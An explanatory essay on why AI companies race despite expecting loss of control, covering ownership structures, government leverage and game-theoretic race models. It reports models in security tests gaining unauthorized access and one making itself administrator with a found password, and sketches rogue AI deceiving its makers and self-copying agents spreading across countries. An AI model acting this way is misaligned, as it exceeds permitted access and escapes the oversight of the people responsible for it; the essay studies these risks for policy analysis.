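# Why AI owners race even when they expect to lose control of advanced AI

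## Who owns advanced AI, and what losing control of it means

Some of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say it may escape human control, yet they keep building it as fast as they can. In October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It told investors that AI could endanger the existence of humanity, that its own success depends largely on having the best models, and that the abilities of those models may outpace its safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Investors still paid a record $81.3 billion for the shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). One explanation for why owners keep racing is that whoever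 stops today may not be among the owners tomorrow, so even a poor chance of staying in control looks better than none. Judging that explanation requires knowing who the owners are and what they stand to lose.

### Title, profit and control

An AI owner is a person, company or state that holds title to leading AI systems, directly or through shares, or that decides how to build and use them. This includes founders and executives, who make those decisions, and shareholders and employees whose stake is large enough to matter. It also includes governments that can commandeer a company or shut off its product.

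Anthropic separates three roles that we usually expect an owner to combine: holding the title, taking the profit and giving the orders. The company had to publish the details to sell its shares.

Anthropic legally owns the Claude models. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Shareholders don't own the models, only a claim on what the company earns from them. They hold this claim through two classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N pays the same but has almost no votes, and its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon's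 and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Two shares that pay nothing carry control of Anthropic. An entity belonging to the seven founders holds the Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything shareholders decide and can't be diluted by issuing new stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's stake at about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, or about 22% for all seven. Together the founders have a claim on less than a quarter of the profits but, counting their ordinary votes, hold about 61% of the voting power. They keep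 that power only while most of them agree. Lichtenberg notes that if no majority forms among the founders, the Class F share's votes follow the split in the public's votes.

Who is in charge is still open to dispute. Formally, the trust picks most of the board. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, since employees receive another class of stock (Class E) with votes on a few special matters. On that reading, the trust gains full control of its role only after enough founders have left.

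Other companies divide the rights of ownership differently. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but held no direct equity in it as of April 2026, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A non-profit foundation held 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove directors, as Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*. Explaining a company's conduct by its owners' interests therefore requires specifying which owners, since a chief executive without shares may care much more about staying in charge than about dividends.

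A government can have some control over AI models it doesn't own. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed, as Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports. By the end of that week, according to Lawfare, the government had apparently dropped that threat and was threatening instead to formally designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody until the department relented at the end of the month, as Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* recounts.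 The government neither owned the models nor profited from them, but it could stop their use. That is a good part of control, though it is less than the ability to build the models or direct what they do.

### Losing control, suddenly or by degrees

Loss of control means that no human or human institution can reliably direct, correct or stop advanced AI. If a board dismisses a founder or a government seizes a laboratory, someone loses control of a company, but people still direct the AI. A system can also misbehave without humans losing control of it. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other people's computer systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to make itself an administrator. These incidents are alarming, but the company could still investigate them and withdraw the models, so it had not lost control of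 them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, an AI system goes rogue: it pursues aims its makers did not intend, perhaps deceives them about it, and they cannot control it. In the second, competition pushes companies and armies to hand one decision after another to AI, because those that keep humans in charge fall behind.

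In the sudden form of losing control, a system might run thousands of copies of itself as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents could find flaws in ordinary software and copy themselves onto machines in dozens of countries over a weekend. If the operators shut down their own data centre on Monday, most of the copies would keep running elsewhere. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

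In the gradual form, control isn't lost on any particular day. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans, then large ones, then write the rules for approving them. The loan officers retire and nobody replaces them. The regulator, who can no longer read the bank's reports as fast as they arrive, buys an AI system to read them. The AI systems still follow instructions, and the off switch still works. But using it would stop payments across a whole city, and nobody is left who could run the bank by hand. Writers on the subject call the society-wide version of this gradual disempowerment. A small part of it is already a business risk for Anthropic, which told investors that autonomous work could happen too fast for human reviewers to monitor.

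Published estimates of the danger seldom separate loss of control from other harms. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, but Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he was including severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as threats to human existence. His estimate for loss of control alone could therefore be much lower.

### Owners now and owners later

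A short-term owner owns AI now, while humans still direct it. A long-term owner still directs advanced AI, or holds an enforceable claim on what it produces, after the AI exceeds human ability. All of today's owners are short-term owners, but it is uncertain which of them, if any, will be long-term owners.

"Short-term" refers to a period of time, not to an owner's motives. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and may well think in centuries, but they are still short-term owners, as is a speculator who buys Class A shares and plans to sell them within hours. Drafting a legal document to last doesn't settle whether someone is a long-term owner either. The trust's share at Anthropic has no expiry date, but whether its holder is a long-term owner depends on whether anyone would still enforce the share's rights in a world where machines are more capable than any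 human.

Everyone else is a non-owner: a person with no say over leading AI systems and no significant share of their profits. This includes most people, whether or not they use AI. A schoolteacher whose pension fund holds a small stake in Anthropic is also a non-owner, because the stake will not change the teacher's life and the company states that ordinary shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

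### Races and the games that describe them

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety work. Companies often compete without racing in this sense. The opposite of racing is pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. Rivals are tempted to race only when finishing first is worth much more than finishing second and taking care slows them down. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls the result a "racing dynamic", in which competitors accept a higher risk of catastrophe to finish sooner. In the extreme case, the race is so close that nobody can win it while using any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance.

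Computing power used for safety research cannot simultaneously train a stronger model. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure does not by itself prove that the company is racing, since nobody knows what share would be enough.

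Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for describing such situations. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a player, counting everything the player cares about. The payoff from cycling to work in the rain, for example, includes the saved fare, the exercise and getting wet. A payoff can also include the welfare of strangers, so using the term doesn't imply that people are selfish.

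The *expected value* of an uncertain outcome is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning a $500 bicycle has an expected value of $50. Someone who goes by expected value will pay $40 for the ticket, knowing there is a nine-in-ten chance of winning nothing.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. For example, when everybody drives on the right, no driver does better by switching to the left alone. Everybody driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have several, and the players won't necessarily end up in a good one.

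In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting (not doing its part) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two flatmates who share a kitchen would each rather do half the cleaning than live with a dirty kitchen, but would most like the other to do it all. In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Two friends who have agreed to carry a wardrobe upstairs are in the same position, because each wants to turn up if the other does but would rather stay at home than wait alone. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference.

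| Payoff to you | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the kitchen (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Carrying the wardrobe (stag hunt) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other person cooperates. In the kitchen, cleaning has an expected value of 3*p*, and shirking has one of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Shirking is better by one point whatever *p* is, so the only equilibrium is for both flatmates to shirk. With the wardrobe, turning up has an expected value of 4*p* and staying in bed has a value of 2, so turning up is better whenever *p* is above one half. There are two equilibria, and which one the flatmates reach depends on whether they trust each other. A convincing promise is therefore enough to get the wardrobe upstairs, but it won't get the kitchen cleaned unless something changes the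 payoffs, such as a landlord who fines whoever shirks. So it matters a good deal which of these games the AI companies are playing.

### How the idea of an AI race developed

The idea predates most of the companies to which it is now applied. Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford circulated a mathematical model of an AI race in 2013, and his book *Superintelligence*, published the following year, introduced a wide readership to the worry about machines beyond human control. In 2017, Bostrom asked whether publishing code and methods might make the race closer by helping rivals keep up with one another. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind declared that the risk of extinction from AI belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Down To Earth recalls, and Hendrycks and colleagues listed the AI race as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk. The dispute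 became fully public in 2026. Hundreds of AI employees signed a call for a slowdown in July, and by September Amodei was also calling for one, with Altman and Elon Musk echoing him. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* collects the replies. President Trump spoke of a hoax, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, of a distraction. Chinese state media attributed the alarm to fear of Chinese competition, but conceded that someone should monitor the technology before humans lose control of it.

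## The argument that an owner must race now to remain an owner later

Put in the owner's own voice, the argument for racing despite the danger has four premises:

1. Whoever leads when AI surpasses human ability will own what follows.
2. If I stop, a rival will build it anyway.
3. My stopping would barely lower the risk that humans lose control.
4. Being a non-owner under a rival's AI is much worse than being the owner.

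So I should race, even if humans will probably lose control.

This argument is reconstructed from several writers, most of whom describe such reasoning in order to criticise it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) comes closest to stating it in full, in a conversation between Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her friends. Grace told them that nobody has a reason to race if the outcome is mutual death. They answered that racing is worthwhile if humanity has even a small chance of surviving, the future would be a bit better with your own side in charge, and the others are going to build powerful AI anyway. Grace suggested working on safety instead, since that would help every competitor. Her friends said it would help only somewhat, because a rival might ignore the research.

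Premise 1 resembles the "strategic monopoly" described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a lead so great that one state decides the fate of its rivals, perhaps indefinitely. President Trump put it more briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated premise 2 on behalf of the United States: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On premise 4, thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the approach of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it. On this view, companies as well as states may have to choose between losing and deploying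 superintelligence themselves.

### An owner's decision rule

A little algebra shows when the conclusion follows. Let *W* be the value to the owner of long-term ownership, *L* the value of living under a rival's controlled AI, and −*D* the value of lost control, whoever's AI escapes. Let *p* be the owner's chance of winning the race, given that humans keep control. The risk of lost control is *q₁* if the owner races and *q₀* if the owner stops, in which case a rival wins for certain, as premise 2 has it. The expected values are then:

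- Racing: (1 − *q₁*)(*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*) − *q₁D*
- Stopping alone: (1 − *q₀*)*L* − *q₀D*

Subtract the second line from the first, collect the terms, and racing pays when

(1 − *q₁*) *p* (*W* − *L*) > (*q₁* − *q₀*)(*L* + *D*).

The left side is the gain from racing, which is the chance that humans keep control, times the chance of winning, times how much better winning is than having a rival win. The right side is the loss, which is the risk that the owner adds by racing, times how much worse a world that nobody controls is than life under a rival's controlled AI.

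Suppose that *W* = 1, *L* = 0 and *D* = 1, so that owning the future is as good as losing control is bad, and life under a rival's AI is worth the same as the present. Suppose also that *p* = 0.5, *q₁* = 0.7 and *q₀* = 0.6. Racing then has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.55, and stopping alone has an expected value of −0.60. The owner should race, even though humans will probably lose control and a joint halt would be better, at 0, because it leaves things as they are. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

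| | Racing | Stopping alone | Everybody halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | −0.55 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Lost control is twice as bad (*D* = 2) | −1.25 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Stopping does not lower the risk (*q₀* = 0.7) | −0.55 | −0.70 | 0 |

The last row shows how somebody can expect disaster and still race. If *q₁* equals *q₀*, the right side of the rule is zero and racing is the better choice at any risk below certainty. Even at a risk of 99%, it comes out ahead by 0.005. The owner faces the same danger either way, and racing offers a chance of being in charge in the one case in a hundred where somebody is. So we can infer little about whether an owner will race from the owner's estimate of the total risk. The risk added by racing matters much more. In the first case, the owner could add up to 13 percentage points before stopping became the better choice. With *D* = 2 the limit falls to 8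 points, and with *D* = 10 to about 2.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. In the example, the threshold is *D* = 1.5.

People have set that value very differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million. Suppose somebody applied Compton's limit to an AI race, with an even chance of winning and no risk from stopping. They would have to think lost control about 170,000 times as bad as winning is good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials will reason like the Cold Warriors who said "Better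 dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind. An official who accepts an added risk of 10% on the same terms values *D* at 4.5 or less.

The chance of winning also matters. In the first case, the owner needs a *p* above one third, which not every company in a field of four or five can have. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that the risk of losing control makes winning less valuable, because a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently) requires that someone still controls the leading systems. They conclude that a country should lower its estimate of what it gains from racing, even when its opponents are not racing. The factor (1 − *q₁*) in the rule makes that correction.

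The most fragile assumption is that a rival is certain to keep racing. In the first case, a one in twelve chance that everybody else would stop when the owner did would make stopping as good as racing. An owner with a bleaker view of life under a rival would need a higher chance, about 22% with *L* = −0.5. Premises 2 and 4 support each other, since an owner who dreads a rival's victory will demand much better evidence that the rival would stop.

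### Other motives for racing

The fact that people race to build AI does not show that this argument is correct or that it motivates them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are making a mistake. People may likewise build AI very fast when this does not serve even their selfish interests, or for reasons unrelated to remaining an owner.

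The simplest motive is greed. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. A company whose AI can replace workers one for one could therefore take in trillions. An owner can race for that money without any view about who will direct AI in 2050.

Other owners do not believe in the risk. They set *q₁* and *q₀* near zero and race because they would rather win than lose. Trump's talk of a hoax fits this explanation, but Anthropic's warnings to its own investors do not fit it well.

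A third kind of owner accepts the risk but thinks it is outweighed by the benefits, such as cures for most diseases and perhaps an end to ageing. Grace observes that a delay may be fine for future generations but could mean that people alive now die just before utopia arrives. An owner who thinks this way cares how soon advanced AI arrives but hardly cares who builds it, so *L* is nearly as high as *W*.

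Another argument, which might be called the custodial claim, is that a careful owner should win so that a careless one does not. According to Aguirre, each racer is betting that it would be the best holder of the power that AI confers; companies see themselves as responsible stewards, and nations as guardians against hostile powers. This claim changes the rule in two ways. The difference *W* − *L* now stands for what the world gains from the better winner. And if the careful owner displaces a more reckless one, racing lowers the risk, so *q₁* is smaller than *q₀*, the right side is negative, and racing is worthwhile however small the chance of winning. If true, the claim would justify racing better than the wish to remain an owner does, but every competitor can make it and only one of them can be the most careful. Grace also doubts that the winner's values matter as much as people suppose,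 since any humans with access to vast intelligence probably have a similar chance of a good future. Her friends replied that a foolish winner might make its half-considered values permanent.

Two hypothetical offers would help to separate the motives.

| Why the owner races | Accept a halt that binds everybody? | Accept victory by a more careful rival? |
|---|---|---|
| To remain an owner | Yes, if the risk is high | No |
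| Greed | Not while it costs profits | No |
| Disbelief in the risk | No | No |
| Benefits outweigh the risk | At most a short one | Yes |
| Custodial claim | Yes, if the risk is high | Yes |

A chief executive can hold shares, fear advanced AI and trust competitors less than colleagues at the same time. The offers would then show which of these motives prevails when they conflict.

### The resemblance to preventive war

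A state wages preventive war when it attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have traced wars to the fear that a rival is growing faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two cases from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

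The advocates of these attacks preferred war now to inferiority later, even though they did not prefer war to the peace they had. The racing owner makes the same comparison, accepting a bad prospect of −0.55 only because −0.60 is worse. Both choices depend on a forecast of decline, and such forecasts can be wrong. The United States attacked neither country, both built their arsenals, and the subjugation that would have justified attacking them never came. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason to ask for more than fear as evidence for premise 4.

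An important difference is that a successful preventive war removes the rival, whereas racing leaves the rival in place and gives it the same reason to hurry. Racing may even start a real war. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that some leaders who see another state nearing a strategic monopoly would consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against racing on the grounds that the assumption used to justify it, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also implies a higher risk of war between great powers. The rule above leaves out this risk of war, and including it would make racing less attractive.

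It is uncertain how likely such an attack is. thezvi thinks it is far from obvious that a government would risk everything over something so speculative, since states have seldom launched such strikes even when doing so made strategic sense. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible leap in a rival's AI could make leaders willing to do so again.

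### How close the rivals are

For a single company, premise 2 looks sound. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of AI ability with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between the two. If Anthropic had stopped that month, those three American companies would have continued, each already ahead of every Chinese competitor.

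Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag as the time since the best closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The second figure is probably the better guide to ability, since developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months as Washington stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. On any of these estimates, a year's pause by all the American companies would give the followers time to reach today's frontier.

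They might not then be able to go past it at the same speed, because China is very short of computing power. Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips, runs a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, in 2026, the sale alone would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

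Chip production is just as lopsided. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips require as Huawei can use in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly finds that if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would still not reach half of Nvidia's output. These figures are for new chips, and Chinese companies also use chips they have imported or rented abroad.

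Companies with so little computing power may stay within months of the lead partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many observers think Chinese companies have relied on it heavily, although several of the companies deny this. If the observers are right, the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders'. An American halt would then let China draw level but would also deprive it of stronger models to learn from. Premise 2 would still be true in the sense that somebody would eventually build advanced AI, but it would take longer, and safety researchers could use the extra time.

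The argument depends on China's intentions as well as its chips. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and thezvi warns that an American race for it could force China to race too, when it had not been trying very hard. Bessent's statement is an untested prediction about a government. One point in its favour is that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, as Axios reports, so gaining or losing a lead of a few months may soon matter more than it used to.

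Companies that cite China also draw attention away from their American competitors. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Google and Anthropic would benefit first, and the US government has the authority to restrain all three together. Aguirre complains that companies use competition with China to resist regulation. He cites Meta, which argued in 2025 both that America must cement its lead and that Meta should release its most powerful systems openly, which would give America's rivals access to them. A company that believed premises 2 and 4 about China would be unlikely to release its models openly.

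### Whether one owner's restraint changes what others do

Premise 3 is easy to miss. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025) gives one person's guesses at the odds facing a company leader: a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and, if it comes, a 30% chance of human extinction and a 40% chance that the winner becomes a permanent dictator. It gives the leader a one-in-three chance of being that winner. The risk of extinction is therefore 7.5% and the leader's chance of victory about 3.3%, and the letter advises the leader to quit. A reader replied that quitting would eliminate the chance of victory, and asked how it would reduce the risk of extinction. If it would not, the comparison of 7.5% with 3.3% is irrelevant to the decision. The letter writer answered that a leader who quit could work full-time to persuade colleagues and the public, or run for office to get a pause, but admitted to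 having no detailed plan.

Grace answers more precisely that an owner who stops racing can do something else that lowers the risk. She built a simple model in which you and an opponent each divide your effort between speed and safety. In one case, your opponent puts everything into speed, and moving all your effort into safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Your opponent is also somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and your safety work is half as useful to your opponent as it is to you. In the model, you still do best to put everything into safety, because this brings the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more than your lost chance of winning.

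Grace says that the model is probably not very good, and the result depends on the assumption about shared safety work, which her friends disputed. But the model shows how a company that stops racing could still contribute to safety. In the worked example above, the company would need to bring *q₀* down from 0.6 to below 0.55 for stopping to be the better choice. Publishing safety methods that rivals can easily use might do that. Methods that slow rivals down probably would not, because rivals who are racing are unlikely to use them.

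Grace also cites technologies that people have declined to pursue. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic manipulation of people, without explicit agreement, and when somebody in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that restraint can spread through stigma, imitation and good information as well as treaties.

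These cases count against the idea that somebody always builds whatever is possible. They give less support to a company thinking of stopping alone. In the vaccine case a regulator stopped everybody under its authority, and the DNA researchers stopped together. Cloning is the best parallel, since each country held back without a promise from the others, but nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in cloning. None of Grace's examples involves a leading company that halted its main product and saw its competitors follow.

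The objections that Grace collects, several of them from the blogger Scott Alexander, mostly concern who would heed a call for restraint. Pressure to slow down would work best on the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless actors would decide the outcome. Coordinating the whole world is extraordinarily hard. Some people also think that slowing down now would make later progress more abrupt, for instance because chips would keep improving during a pause and whoever resumed could use the better chips all at once. Grace replies that the worry about China is symmetrical. If the US government would restrain its companies were it not for China, then the Chinese government is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

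Grace later applied the point to the companies themselves. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks what exactly prevents Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis (who runs Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei from agreeing to a mutual pause, given that all four say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She grants that they would also need the leader of China. They would need Mark Zuckerberg too, whose company is ahead of every Chinese one and who in August 2026 was still calling for action to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, as Rendall and colleagues record.

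Anthropic's conduct suggests that restraint by one company depends on restraint by the rest. In early 2026 it dropped a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that the writer Robin Sloan reproduces, the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, has since said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The institute wants to help build systems that would let each developer verify that the others have stopped. Until such systems exist, every company can truthfully say that its rivals would continue without it, partly because those rivals use the same argument to justify continuing.

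## Models in which owners race although they expect to lose by it

The decision rule above treats the risks as fixed and considers one owner at a time. But in a race, each owner affects the risk to all the others and has to guess what they will do. In three of the game-theoretic models of this situation, owners who calculate correctly still end up in a race that leaves them all worse off.

### Cutting safety to win

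The earliest is the Oxford model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

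A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

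- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Its own victory is worth *s* to it and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing gains it *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and therefore

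*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 1/5 and run an 80% risk. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk is zero. A higher *µ* also reduces the risk, because differences in ability then usually decide the race and cutting corners seldom changes the winner. With *µ* = 2, two teams choose complete safety even with an enmity of 1.

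The teams could reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts. Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 start out completely safe, each with an expected payoff of 0.50. If one cuts its safety to 0.82, its own payoff rises to 0.54 and the other's falls to 0.33. The other team then does better by cutting too, and the cuts continue until both reach a safety of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of only 0.25. They stop there because lower safety makes winning worth less. Five teams that go through the same process end up with 0.04 each instead of 0.20.

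Knowing more makes the teams less safe. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *µ* = *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

If everybody's capability is public, what matters is the lead *Δ* of the best team over the second. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that. The average lead between two random teams is 1/3, so the risk is again 67%. The formulas give these risks of disaster for *µ* = 1:

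| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, but it makes two teams completely safe only if they are ignorant of their capabilities. Today's companies know more than that, since published rankings compare their models within days of release. The last column probably fits their situation best, although they can still hide what they have not released.

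Enmity can be read as a measure of how bad it is to become a non-owner. In terms of the decision rule, *e* is (*W* − *L*)/(*W* + *D*), which is how much worse a rival's win is for an owner than its own win, divided by how much worse a disaster is than its own win. The owner in the first worked example, with *W* = 1, *L* = 0 and *D* = 1, has an *e* of 0.5. Cold Warriors who would rather die than live under communism have an *e* above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The premise that life as a non-owner would be terrible is thus a claim that *e* is high, and owners who believe it will take less care even if it is false.

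The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. A slower team can find a better method by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a model in which a lead only makes victory more likely. In that model, races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. The 2013 figures are therefore probably too high for a race in which luck plays a large part. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the winner's AI, and a losing team's AI could also escape control.

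### Too many competitors

Armstrong and colleagues treat disaster as the worst possible outcome and give it a value of zero, so winning never has a negative value in their model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine when it does. Firms in their model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but makes the firm take longer to build AGI.

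When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to bring doom when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part. Firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

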